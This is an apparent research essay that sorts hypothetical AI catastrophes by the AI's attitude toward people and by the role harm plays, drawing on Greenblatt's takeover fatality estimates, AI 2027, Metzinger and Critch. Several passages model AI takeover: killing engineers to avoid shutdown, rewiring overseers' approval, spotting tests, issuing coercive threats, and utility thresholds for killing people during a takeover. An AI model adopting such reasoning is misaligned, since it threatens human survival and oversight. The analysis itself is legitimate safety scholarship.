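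More generally, Soares argues that it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before they have wisdom. He observes that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power to do so. A baby is an even harder case, because an AI that tried to satisfy the baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

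Another participant asked why an AI with this worry wouldn't leave the weaker creatures alone. That would avoid harm from granting wishes, but not harm the creatures would suffer anyway, such as disease. The exchange moved Soares somewhat toward the view that an AI would keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them. He thought the argument plausibly supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, and he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

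Christiano seems to have the better argument about survival, because people understand death and can refuse it. Soares's worry about gradual change is harder to answer, because it applies even to an AI that sincerely asks permission. The word "slight" doesn't resolve the worry either, since a very small share of a superintelligence's resources could change everyone on Earth.

Even people who aren't foolish may be unable to say what they want from an AI, because they may not be able to understand what it is doing. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes a thought experiment in which people try to do what ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. In one scenario, people take great satisfaction in killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to be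 speared. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants would think this worse than having no humans around, but nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant.

Conitzer also imagines people taking the obvious precaution of allowing only actions that the ants would recognize. They may lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they may not develop an antifungal treatment, because it is too far beyond what ants understand. The fungus spreads and many colonies collapse. In another scenario, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It concludes that they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the options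 would be very different creatures.

The analogy assumes that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants, and Conitzer suspects that many researchers have a smaller gap in mind. People also understand much more than ants do, including what it means to be killed or locked up, so asking people would prevent the most obvious disasters. Asking would be less effective against harms that nobody could recognize, and a strict rule against doing anything people don't understand could deprive them of cures.

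### A good world and the people already in it

Christiano's exception for utilitarians points to a difference between wanting the world to be good and respecting the people who live in it. Carlsmith develops this difference in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to the paperclip maximizer. Classical utilitarianism is the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power could have reason to kill everyone, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently. Their atoms could instead become "hedonium", a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible.

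An AI that wanted to fill the universe with beauty or fun instead of pleasure would face the same choice, because people as they are now are very unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of their atoms by either standard. Carlsmith is describing what the theory implies for an agent with enormous power, and doesn't suggest that actual utilitarians plan to kill anyone.

Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean a direct response to what others want. He takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society he would want to change. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a nice person wouldn't slaughter the aliens to escape, even if he could get away with it. For Carlsmith, the fact that the aliens don't want to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons might outweigh it.

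Niceness also includes respect for boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbors kindly and spend their own money on filling their houses with paperclips. Someone who cares only about maximizing welfare would consider this a waste of resources, as they would if a man watched trashy television when he would enjoy Mozart more. A liberal would leave both the group and the man alone. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs. An AI that had strong meddling preferences and sincerely wanted people to be well might confine them for their own protection.

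Respect for boundaries has limits. Carlsmith doesn't think, for example, that a parent's privacy protects child abuse. He also rejects the extreme view that only satisfying everyone's preferences matters, partly because some people are sadists. Niceness wouldn't guarantee a good future either, because a society could respect everyone's property and pass its laws democratically and still lose love, joy and even consciousness. A good AI would need some concern for outcomes as well as respect for the people affected.

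Respect would still prevent most of the disasters described so far. An AI that gave enough weight to people's refusal would not turn them into hedonium, fix their faces in smiles, lock them up for their safety or send them early to paradise. But it would give the city the unsafe drug, because everyone had agreed to take it.

### Is the smile maximizer benevolent?

A machine that prints smiley faces across the universe is indifferent to people, however kind its makers were. A machine that fixes real human faces in permanent smiles is harder to classify, because it has a human-directed goal: a final goal whose content refers to people, whether or not it is good for them. An AI that wanted every human being to stand on one leg would also have a human-directed goal, but nobody would call it benevolent.

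Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, doubts that such machines make sense. One example he criticizes is a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent. He imagines the programmers telling the AI that its plan conflicts with their intentions and must be the result of a design error, and argues that the story works only if the AI replies, "I don't care."

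Loosemore concludes that the story is incoherent, because an intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong and would take the programmers' evidence seriously. This is a good objection if the AI is trying to find out what makes people happy. But an AI that replies "I don't care" may understand happiness and know exactly what the programmers meant, but want something else. In that case the story is coherent, but the AI was never benevolent.

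An AI is benevolent toward people only if it would change how it measures their good when it learned that people who score high on that measure are faring badly. Suppose an AI that counts smiles learns that the people with permanent smiles are in agony. It would stop counting smiles if it had taken them as a sign of happiness, but the agony would make no difference if it wanted the smiles themselves.

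The AI can't judge whether people are doing badly by the measure in question, since a count of smiles will always show that smiling people are doing well. It has to accept other evidence, such as complaints and attempts to escape, though it doesn't have to give in to every complaint. A doctor who vaccinates a screaming child may be entirely benevolent, as long as she would stop if she learned the vaccine was poisonous.

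An AI might also tamper with the evidence. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before acting would rewire them before checking. The answer depends on whether the AI treats their approval as its goal or as evidence that people are faring well. Faking approval would achieve the goal as well as earning it would, but it would be pointless for an AI that uses approval as evidence, because it wouldn't make anyone better off.

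Three of the four errors come in two versions, and only one version of each counts as misguided benevolence under this criterion.

| Error | Misguided benevolence | A goal that only refers to people or their welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | The AI thinks that smiles show happiness | The AI wants smiles |
| Wrong beneficiaries | The AI wrongly thinks that worms can suffer as much as people | The AI wants as many contented animals as possible, whatever happens to people |
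| Welfare without self-determination | The AI thinks that people are better off in confinement | The AI wants people to be uninjured |
| False beliefs about the facts | The AI thinks that the drug is safe | None, because the error is already a mistaken belief |

The AI that replaces everyone with hedonium is the hardest case to classify. It may have no false beliefs. It knows that everyone will die, counts their deaths as a loss and expects the new pleasure to be greater. Being told about the deaths won't change its plan, because it has already taken them into account. By this criterion, it is benevolent toward welfare in general but not toward people. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that uploads everyone into a computer as copies with no conscious experience. If it did this because it wrongly believed that the copies were conscious, it would stop once somebody told it the truth, although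 there might be nobody left to do so. That AI would count as benevolent toward people, because its plan depends on a factual mistake.

The criterion is hard to apply because, while an AI is weak, wanting people's smiles and wanting their happiness lead to nearly the same behavior. An AI that wants smiles also has a good reason to promise that it would change its measure if people turned out to be miserable. To tell the two apart, someone would have to put the AI in a situation where smiles and happiness don't go together, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level. A clever enough AI might recognize the situation as a test.

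## Whether attitude and role are independent

A well-meaning AI might kill people to send them to paradise, or poison them with a drug it believes is safe. Its attitude is the same in both cases, but the deaths are a means to paradise in the first and a by-product of treatment in the second. This suggests that attitude and role are independent, which could mean two things.

Weak independence means that every combination of an attitude with a role is possible. Strong independence means that knowing an AI's attitude doesn't help you predict the role of the harm it does, or the reverse. People's height and weight are independent only in the weak sense. Tall people can be light and short people heavy, but a man who is two meters tall very likely weighs more than average.

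Weak independence requires every combination of attitude and role to have a probability above zero. Strong independence requires that P(role | attitude) = P(role) for every pair, so each combination has probability P(attitude) × P(role). If every attitude and every role is possible, that product is never zero, so strong independence implies weak independence, and a single impossible combination would refute both.

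Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim of the weak kind, because it leaves open whether intelligent systems are more likely to have some goals than others. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes six kinds of AI catastrophe along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and reach, but properties with separate dimensions may still vary together, as height and weight do.

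### The nine combinations

The table gives a case for each combination of attitude and role, including two doubtful ones.

| Attitude | Harm as an end | Harm as a means | Harm as a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | An AI tortures people because it wants them to suffer | An AI that wants people to suffer kills the engineers who could switch it off | An AI that wants its captives to suffer for decades loses some of them to fumes from its machines |
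| Indifference | Doubtful: an AI wants as few living cells to exist as possible | An AI that wants paperclips kills the engineers who could switch it off | An AI that wants paperclips overheats the planet with its factories |
| Misguided benevolence | Doubtful: an AI thinks that not existing is the best thing for people | An AI locks people up so that they can't get injured | An AI gives people a poisonous drug that it believes is safe |

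It might seem that a malicious AI could never cause harm only as a by-product, because an AI that wants people to fare badly gets something it wants from every harm it foresees. When it kills the engineers to stay switched on, their deaths are probably an end as well as a means.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), a survey of who might destroy the world, describes a doomsday cult that accidentally releases a deadly pathogen while preparing for its "big day". The cult is like Louis, who ran over the uncle he was on his way to kill. The deaths played no part in what the cult was doing at the time, but it seems odd to call them a by-product when they are what the cult wanted.

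The captives are a better example. The AI wants them to suffer for as long as possible, so it would rather keep them alive. It foresees that some will die from poor ventilation, but it lets them die because better ventilation would take resources away from capturing more people. A malicious AI can therefore cause harm purely as a by-product, but only if it wants a different kind of harm or doesn't foresee the harm it causes.

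### Deaths under another description

An indifferent AI that harms people as an end in itself looks like a contradiction. If "harm" means making people fare badly, the combination is impossible by definition, because the AI would have to want people to fare badly while giving no weight to how they fare.

However, a final goal can include people's deaths even if it gives no weight to how people fare. Suppose an AI wants as few living cells to exist as possible. In the formula U(x) = g(x) + wV(x), the number of cells belongs to g, and w is zero. People's deaths, like those of bacteria, are part of this goal. They are not a means, because the AI wants nothing further from them, and they are not a by-product, because a plan that left people's cells alive would achieve less of what the AI wants.

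This AI is not malicious, because it would not object if people could live on happily as computer programs after their bodies had died. A malicious AI would object to their happiness. The possibility also shows that the AI strictly needs only the cells to die, not the people, which is the closeness problem again.

Whether this cell of the grid is empty therefore depends on whether "harm" means only faring badly or also includes death, however it is described. The wider meaning is more useful for predicting what the AI will do. A paperclip maximizer might leave people alone if it could get its metal more easily elsewhere. The AI that wants fewer living cells would still have reason to kill them however much raw material it had, even though both AIs are indifferent to people.

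### When extinction counts as a kindness

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that fully respects the values people gave it and understands their minds better than they do. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realize, and it concludes that preventing suffering matters more than creating joy. Because it also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whatever the arguments against it.

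Metzinger offers the scenario as a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He adds that anti-natalists, who think that coming into existence is bad, generally want people to stop having children and don't call for killing anyone.

Philosophers had discussed a more violent version long before. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. In its simplest form, negative utilitarianism makes minimizing suffering the only duty. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart took this as an objection to the theory, because using the weapon would be wicked. The philosopher Simon Knutsson traces the argument to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish against his own moral theory.

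Smart's ruler wants extinction only as a means to end suffering, so he would have no reason to use the weapon if he had a drug that ended all suffering. Extinction is also only a means for Metzinger's AI if it regards non-existence as the lesser evil. Metzinger considers whether meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain could make people's lives worth living, perhaps with the AI's help. If so, an AI that only wanted to prevent suffering could let people live, although Metzinger points out that wild animals would still suffer.

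But Metzinger also asks whether the AI might think non-existence was the best state of affairs and not just the lesser evil. Such an AI would value people's non-existence in itself, as what is good for them, and would not regard it as a harm.

A benevolent AI cannot pursue harm as an end if "harm" means what the AI considers bad for people, but it can if "harm" means what people consider bad for themselves. A classification of dangers to people should use the second meaning. Otherwise, an AI could kill everyone, believing this was good for them, and the role scheme would record no harm. The AI's own opinion belongs in the attitude scheme.

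People disagree about extinction too. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only if it causes suffering or cuts lives short, and would see nothing wrong with this outcome. Others would call it a tragedy because all later generations would be lost. But nearly everyone, including most people who would welcome human extinction, agrees that it would be bad to kill people against their will. If an AI did this because it thought non-existence was best for them, that would be a fairly clear case of harm as an end.

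By the criterion used for the smile maximizer, such an AI is benevolent only if evidence that people were faring badly by its measure could change that measure. An AI can meet this condition and still want extinction for its own sake, even though its openness to persuasion might suggest that it wants extinction only because of a belief. Similarly, a person can value knowledge for its own sake and still listen to an argument that knowledge is worthless.

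Metzinger predicts that people would immediately declare war on an AI like the one he describes. If the AI fought back, it would have a second reason to kill them, because they would be in its way. Its benevolence would do little to restrain it, since it would believe that killing them was good for them.

All nine combinations are possible if "harm" includes death, however it is described, and if people's own view of harm is the one that counts. Weak independence then holds, although two of the combinations require very unusual goals or beliefs.

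### The aims and motives of people who would destroy the world

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a similar claim about people who would destroy the world. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists four aims they might have: to kill a large part of the population, destroy civilization, start a global war, or cause human extinction. Torres describes these aims as "largely orthogonal" to the motives behind them.

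Torres's other writings contain examples of both halves of this claim. The two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 apparently wanted revenge for bullying. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, wanted revenge on the town that had fined him. In 2004 he spent more than two hours knocking down buildings with an armored bulldozer, and some sympathetic residents said he went out of his way not to injure anyone. Their motives were much the same, but the students aimed to kill people and Heemeyer aimed to destroy property.

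The same aim can also come from different attitudes. The philosopher David Benatar thinks human extinction would be good because there would be no more pain. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, wants humanity gone for the sake of the rest of nature. Benatar's reason is concern for people, while the Front's has little to do with how people fare.

These examples support weak independence but count against strong independence. Benatar thinks extinction is acceptable only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. The Gaia Liberation Front has called for someone to use engineered diseases to kill everyone. Someone who knew only that Benatar cared about people and the Gaia Liberation Front did not could have guessed which of them would accept killing.

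Torres's claim applies only partly to AI. All four aims are outcomes an agent deliberately seeks, as ends or as means, so they exclude harm that is a by-product. Torres treats accidents separately and suspects that far more people could cause a global catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose.

Motives and aims may also be more independent in AIs than in people, at least when the motive is a wish for power. Torres argues that anyone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not mind dying too. This excludes most governments and political terrorists, whose plans depend on their own survival, so an ordinary wish for power rarely leads people to try to kill everyone. The same wish could lead an AI to do so, because it could outlive humanity and might have no use for subjects.

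### How people might die in an AI takeover

Historical examples can prove that a combination occurs, but strong independence is about how often each one does. Nobody has frequencies for AI takeovers, so the best available evidence is informed guesswork. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives some estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Assuming misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, he expects about 50% of people to die on average and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

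Greenblatt separates three causes of death. The table adds the role that the deaths would usually play.

| Cause | Usual role | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | Means | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Industrial expansion | By-product | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people or do something equivalent | End or means | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

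The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his total of 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly 50%.

He estimates a 75% chance that industrial expansion would not kill a large fraction of people. He starts with about an 85% chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, either because they cared or because other powerful beings might reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which lowers the figure to 68%, and he rounds this to 70%. He raises it to 75% because some AIs would have much stronger motives and some might not want to expand quickly.

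Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion below the post, he put the chance that expansion would kill most people at about 35% and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

Greenblatt's causes do not match the roles exactly. Expansion kills people as a by-product if factories boil the oceans, but as a means if the AI takes living things apart for material. His estimate for an active wish to kill is not an estimate of malice either, because his definition of death includes changing people so drastically, without their informed consent, that they would consider it as bad as dying. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Such an AI might be benevolent but misguided, or it might have a goal that involves people without caring how they fare.

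He thinks an AI could acquire such a goal because people feature so heavily in its training. But he considers this unlikely to cause many deaths, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. An AI might also kill people to carry out a threat, in which case the deaths would be a means to some other goal.

### What slight care can and can't prevent

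Greenblatt's account of what an AI's concern for people would change helps test strong independence. Like Christiano, he thinks an AI that had secured its power would lose very little by keeping people alive, probably less than a month and well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Even an extremely small motive to spare people could therefore prevent the deaths from expansion. But it would do little to prevent deaths that help the AI take over, because sparing people then might mean losing everything.

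Suppose, for illustration, that the most value an AI could get from the universe, apart from people, is 1, and that V is again 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. If the AI has already won and sparing people would lose it a billionth of that value, it spares them whenever w is above a billionth.

Now suppose the AI has not yet won. It has a 0.90 chance of success if it leaves people alive and a 0.95 chance if it kills them, and it gets nothing if it fails. Killing people is worth 0.95, and sparing them is worth 0.90 + w. The AI spares them only if w is above 0.05, which is 50 million times the weight that was enough after it had won. Greenblatt describes a motive of more than one part in a thousand as large, and this AI would need one more than 50 times that threshold.

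The threshold depends on how much killing helps. The table repeats the calculation for other invented situations.

| Situation | Chance of success if the AI spares people | Chance of success if it kills them | Weight needed to spare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are a serious threat | 0.90 | 0.95 | Above 0.05 |
| People are a slight threat | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | Above 0.0005 |
| Killing people provokes dangerous resistance | 0.90 | 0.85 | Above −0.05 |

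If killing would provoke dangerous resistance, an AI with no concern for people would spare them, and so would a mildly malicious one with a weight of −0.01. Greenblatt thinks this could happen, because AIs might want human allies for a time and human coups often kill surprisingly few people. Others in the discussion objected that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and an AI wouldn't need one.

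An AI might also kill only some people. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would help a takeover more than killing 30%. Suppose killing the first 30% raises the chance of success by 0.04 and killing another 60% raises it by only 0.01. If V is the share of people who survive, an AI that gives V a weight of 0.05 would count the first group of deaths as a loss of 0.015 and the second as a loss of 0.03. Only the first loss is smaller than the matching gain, so the AI would kill just 30% of people.

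Once an AI is strong enough, people pose very little threat to it. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that assigning several superintelligent police to every person would take far less than a trillionth of an advanced AI's resources. The AI would then gain very little by killing people, so it would spare them if it gave their welfare even a little weight.

Greenblatt also lists ways in which an AI that cares slightly about people could fail to protect them even after it has won. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, so that any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources. Or the AI might never get around to protecting people, as often happens with minor priorities in human organizations. Even a successful effort might save people and little else,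 since an AI could keep them in shelters while it destroyed the rest of the natural world.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post made a more basic objection. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his money on apples. Likewise, an AI that cared slightly about people might spend none of its resources on them, because it would always have a better use for them elsewhere.

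The objection matters because a billionth of the universe is still enormous. Suppose the AI can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and must give up one galaxy to spare people. If it values people's survival as much as a million stars, it cares about them in an ordinary sense. But it will let them die, because a million stars are only a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy. The weight on people's survival in the formula is 10⁶/10²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁴, far below the threshold of 10⁻⁹.

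Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount turned out to be. He finds this sort of care natural, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The critics answered that it may be natural for people but not for an advanced AI. Both sides use the same calculation but disagree about how likely an AI is to have a weight above the threshold.

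### How much attitude reveals about role

The thresholds show why strong independence fails. In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 takeovers, 30 by AIs that give people no weight and 70 by AIs that give them a weight of one millionth. In 40% of each group, killing people would raise the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95, so the AI kills everyone. In the other 60%, killing would not help, so the AI takes over without killing anyone and begins to expand.

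| Weight on people's good | Deaths as a means | Deaths as a by-product | People survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| One millionth | 28 | 0 | 42 |

If an AI with no concern for people kills everyone, the deaths are a by-product in 18 of 30 cases, but if it has slight concern, they are always a means. The role one should expect the harm to play therefore depends on how much the AI cares about people.

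The reverse inference, from role to attitude, depends on the role. If the deaths were a by-product, the AI certainly gave people no weight. If they were a means, and so happened during the takeover, the chance that it gave people no weight is 12 in 40, the same 30% as before anyone died. By-product deaths would be weaker evidence if slight care sometimes failed to protect people. If it failed in a fifth of the 42 cases where people survived, about 8 more cases would have by-product deaths. After such deaths, the chance that the AI gave people no weight would then be about 70%.

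All 100 of these AIs would count as indifferent under the attitude scheme, because a weight of a millionth is almost nothing. In this example, the useful information is the exact weight, not the class.

The classes are a better guide to whether an AI will want harm as an end. Schopenhauer's account of malice implies that a malicious AI will want almost any harm it foresees as an end, even when the harm also serves another purpose. An indifferent AI will want harm as an end only if its goal happens to include people's deaths under another description, and a benevolent one only if it mistakes the harm for a benefit. Inferring malice from harm as an end is less certain. Malice is the natural explanation, but Metzinger's AI and the one that wants fewer living cells are possible exceptions.

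Strong independence is therefore false in general, but it is much closer to true while an AI is still fighting for power. If killing people would raise its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95, every AI that gave their survival a weight below 0.05 would kill them, whether it was malicious, indifferent or mildly benevolent. After winning, a malicious AI might torture people, an indifferent one might let its factories kill them, and one that valued their survival at slightly more than a billionth of everything else would keep them alive.

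## Cases that each scheme sorts badly

The nine-cell grid works best when one agent with one attitude causes something everybody would recognize as a harm. Seven cases don't fit that description. Four are hard to sort mainly by attitude, because the attitude is strange, irrelevant to the harm, held by someone else or missing. The other three are hard to sort mainly by role, because it is unclear what the harm is or whether the AI had any plan that included it.

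### People as a collection

AI 2027, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues written as a story, has two endings. In the worse one, an AI called Consensus-1 builds factories around people for about three months in 2030, then decides they are too much of an impediment and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. The AI also keeps bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like offices all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose goals shaped those of Consensus-1.

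The killing is easy to classify. People were in the way, so their deaths were a means, of the eliminative kind. Under the attitude scheme, the AI is indifferent. This fits the story, in which Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humanity wants, just as most people have almost none for what insects want. But a butterfly collector doesn't care what insects want either. He neither hates butterflies nor wishes them well, yet it would be odd to say that they don't matter to him, since he goes out looking for them.

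Yudkowsky and Soares describe other AIs of this type in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. One has drives that resemble curiosity and conservationism, which observers might welcome as signs that it was becoming humane, but it preserves an edited version of humanity that it finds more agreeable. Another lets people grow and change but steers the changes toward its own peculiar preferences. A commenter on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research guessed that an AI that took over with some trace of its human-related training goals would almost always simulate crude copies of people praising its work around the clock.

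All of these AIs have goals about people that are neither kind nor cruel. In the formula U(x) = g(x) + wV(x), the features that the AI wants people to have belong to g, and w can be zero. "Indifference" is therefore correct by definition, but it suggests the wrong precautions. People might survive an AI that wanted only metal by being harmless and living where there was no metal, but a collector would seek them out anyway.

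A little kindness wouldn't help much either. Suppose leaving people alone would take a billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI gives their welfare a weight of one millionth, a thousand times what it would need to spare them. Suppose it also gives a weight of one thousandth to the existence of people who admire its work. If editing people to admire its work would completely destroy their welfare, the AI would lose a millionth of what it could value and gain a thousandth, so it would edit them. The argument that slight care is enough to save humanity assumes that the AI has no stronger, conflicting preference about people.

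The role scheme handles the editing better than the attitude scheme. If harm is judged by the victims' view, the editing is a harm that the AI pursues as an end, and a reader who knows this will at least not expect the AI to stop once it has enough raw material.

### Threats that the AI would rather not carry out

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a declaration that, if something happens, you will do what you would then clearly prefer not to do. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would have reason to call them anyway.

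Suppose an AI threatens to cut off a city's electricity unless a government hands over a data center. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the same structure as one of Schelling's examples.

| Outcome | Value to the AI | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|
| The government refuses and the AI does nothing | 1 | 2 |
| The government refuses and the AI causes the blackout | 0 | 0 |
| The government gives in | 2 | 1 |

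If the AI is free to choose after a refusal, it will do nothing, because 1 is better than 0. The government knows this and refuses. But the AI could first give control of the power grid to a simple program that it can't recall. The government will then give in if it believes the program will act, because 1 is better than 0 for the government too.

If the government gives in with probability p, the threat is worth 2p to the AI on average, compared with 1 for doing nothing. The AI therefore gains from the threat if p is above 50%. At 80%, the threat is worth 1.6. In the 20% of cases where the government refuses, the city loses its electricity, and both sides are worse off than if the AI had never made the threat.

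Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* why even very intelligent agents might end up in conflict. Each side may have private information, such as how much damage it is prepared to suffer, so the other side has to gamble. The two sides may also make incompatible commitments. For example, an AI may commit itself without knowing that the government has already bound itself never to give in to an AI. Being better at making credible commitments doesn't solve that problem, because each side may have to commit itself before it knows what the other has done.

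Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which such commitments kill almost everyone. Political leaders want to look tough, so they program red lines into their countries' drone fleets. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond automatically, which crosses a further line, and so on. The leaders find the process hard to reverse and fear that trying would make them look weak, so the machines go on fighting even as people die out.

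The blackout reveals very little about the AI's attitude. The AI might be indifferent to the people in the city, or it might care about them, and its concern might even be why it would rather not carry out the threat. The role scheme is more informative, but only if it is applied at the right moment. When the blackout begins, it no longer achieves anything for the AI, which would lose nothing if the harm disappeared. The tests for an end and a means would therefore class the harm as a by-product, which is absurd for something the AI arranged on purpose. The harm is a means only as part of the policy the AI adopted earlier, when a credible threat of a blackout was useful to it.

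How an AI commits itself can also change its attitude. An AI that hands the switch to a program keeps its old goals, but one that rewrites its goals so that it wants to hurt anyone who refuses it has become malicious toward those people. This is one reason Macé and colleagues expect training to favor spite in some settings. Schelling noted that an announcement made after the commitment is in effect a warning, because the speaker's incentives have changed. Clifton also describes agents that would rather punish someone indefinitely than accept a worse settlement. These agents act as if they had committed themselves, though they never chose to.

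One of Clifton's proposed safeguards might help distinguish these agents from reluctant ones. Designers could give an AI a "surrogate goal" that made it take threats to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as threats against what its overseers value. An opponent that wanted only concessions could then threaten to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. A malicious opponent would still prefer to hurt people.

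### Obeying a malicious person

An AI whose only final goal is to carry out its orders would torture prisoners if a dictator told it to, and would run a children's hospital just as willingly. It is indifferent under the attitude scheme, but as long as the dictator is in charge, it does exactly what a malicious AI would do.

*Misalignment and misuse*, a short essay by Katja Grace (2020), classifies bad outcomes by whose values they express. In the usual categories, as the essay describes them, misuse means that the people involved wanted the outcome, misalignment means that the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident means that nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error. The torture is plainly misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that sorts risks by who is mainly responsible, also notes that in misuse the AI may work exactly as its designers intended.

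Grace's own example is harder to classify. Bob is considering buying an AI that plans business strategy and would make the difference between his business thriving and struggling. He suspects that if other people keep buying such systems, AIs will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as businesses buy gas vehicles despite expecting climate change to be a catastrophe. The AIs' real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually spend all the resources in the universe on a host of thriving 21st-century businesses.

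The outcome looks like misalignment because it satisfies the AIs' own strange values. It also looks like misuse, since Bob and others like him knew roughly what they were choosing. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, at everyone else's expense, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd exception.

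*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that its areas of risk overlap in this way and are not a categorization. It gives the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The person and the AI both have bad intentions, though not necessarily the same ones.

The remedy is to apply both schemes to each agent separately. The dictator is malicious and wants the prisoners' pain as an end. The AI is indifferent, and the pain is a means to carrying out the dictator's order, since the AI would lose nothing if he canceled it. Classifying them separately also makes it clear that the AI would stop torturing people if a kinder master took over. In the other case, Bob cares too little about people in the distant future, the AI doesn't care about them at all, and the loss of their future is a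 by-product for both. But separate entries don't show that the loss required both Bob and the AI.

### When none of the systems intends the deaths

Bob also needed other buyers, because one business with a clever AI would not have taken over the universe. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, gives a real case of harm from many systems at once. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from various companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

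Critch and Russell extend this to a fictional "production web". Competing companies automate their management, then almost everything else, and companies that keep human workers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they need nothing from people. Each pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status that it learned from human executives. By the time people realize that these goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

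Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree gives such cases a class of their own. It covers scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by killing, and begins by asking whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths. If not, the scenario belongs in class 1. If so, the tree asks who had the intent, which gives four more classes:

1. Nobody intended to kill.
2. States intended to kill.
3. Other human institutions, such as companies, intended to kill.
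4. Individuals or small groups intended to kill.
5. An AI intended to kill.

Every scenario fits at least one class, but putting each scenario into the first class it fits can hide an AI's part in events. If two states started a war and an AI secretly prolonged it to kill both populations, the scenario would go under states, because that class comes before AI. Class 5 also mixes indifference with malice. In Critch and Tsimerman's story for this class, AIs that no longer need people harvest them for building materials and fuel, but an AI that killed everyone out of hatred would also belong there.

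In the story for class 1, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and become the majority of consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and pollution rises to levels that are toxic to people but not to machines. Most people starve. Nobody aims to kill them, but when some protest violently, the machines kill the protesters "as pests".

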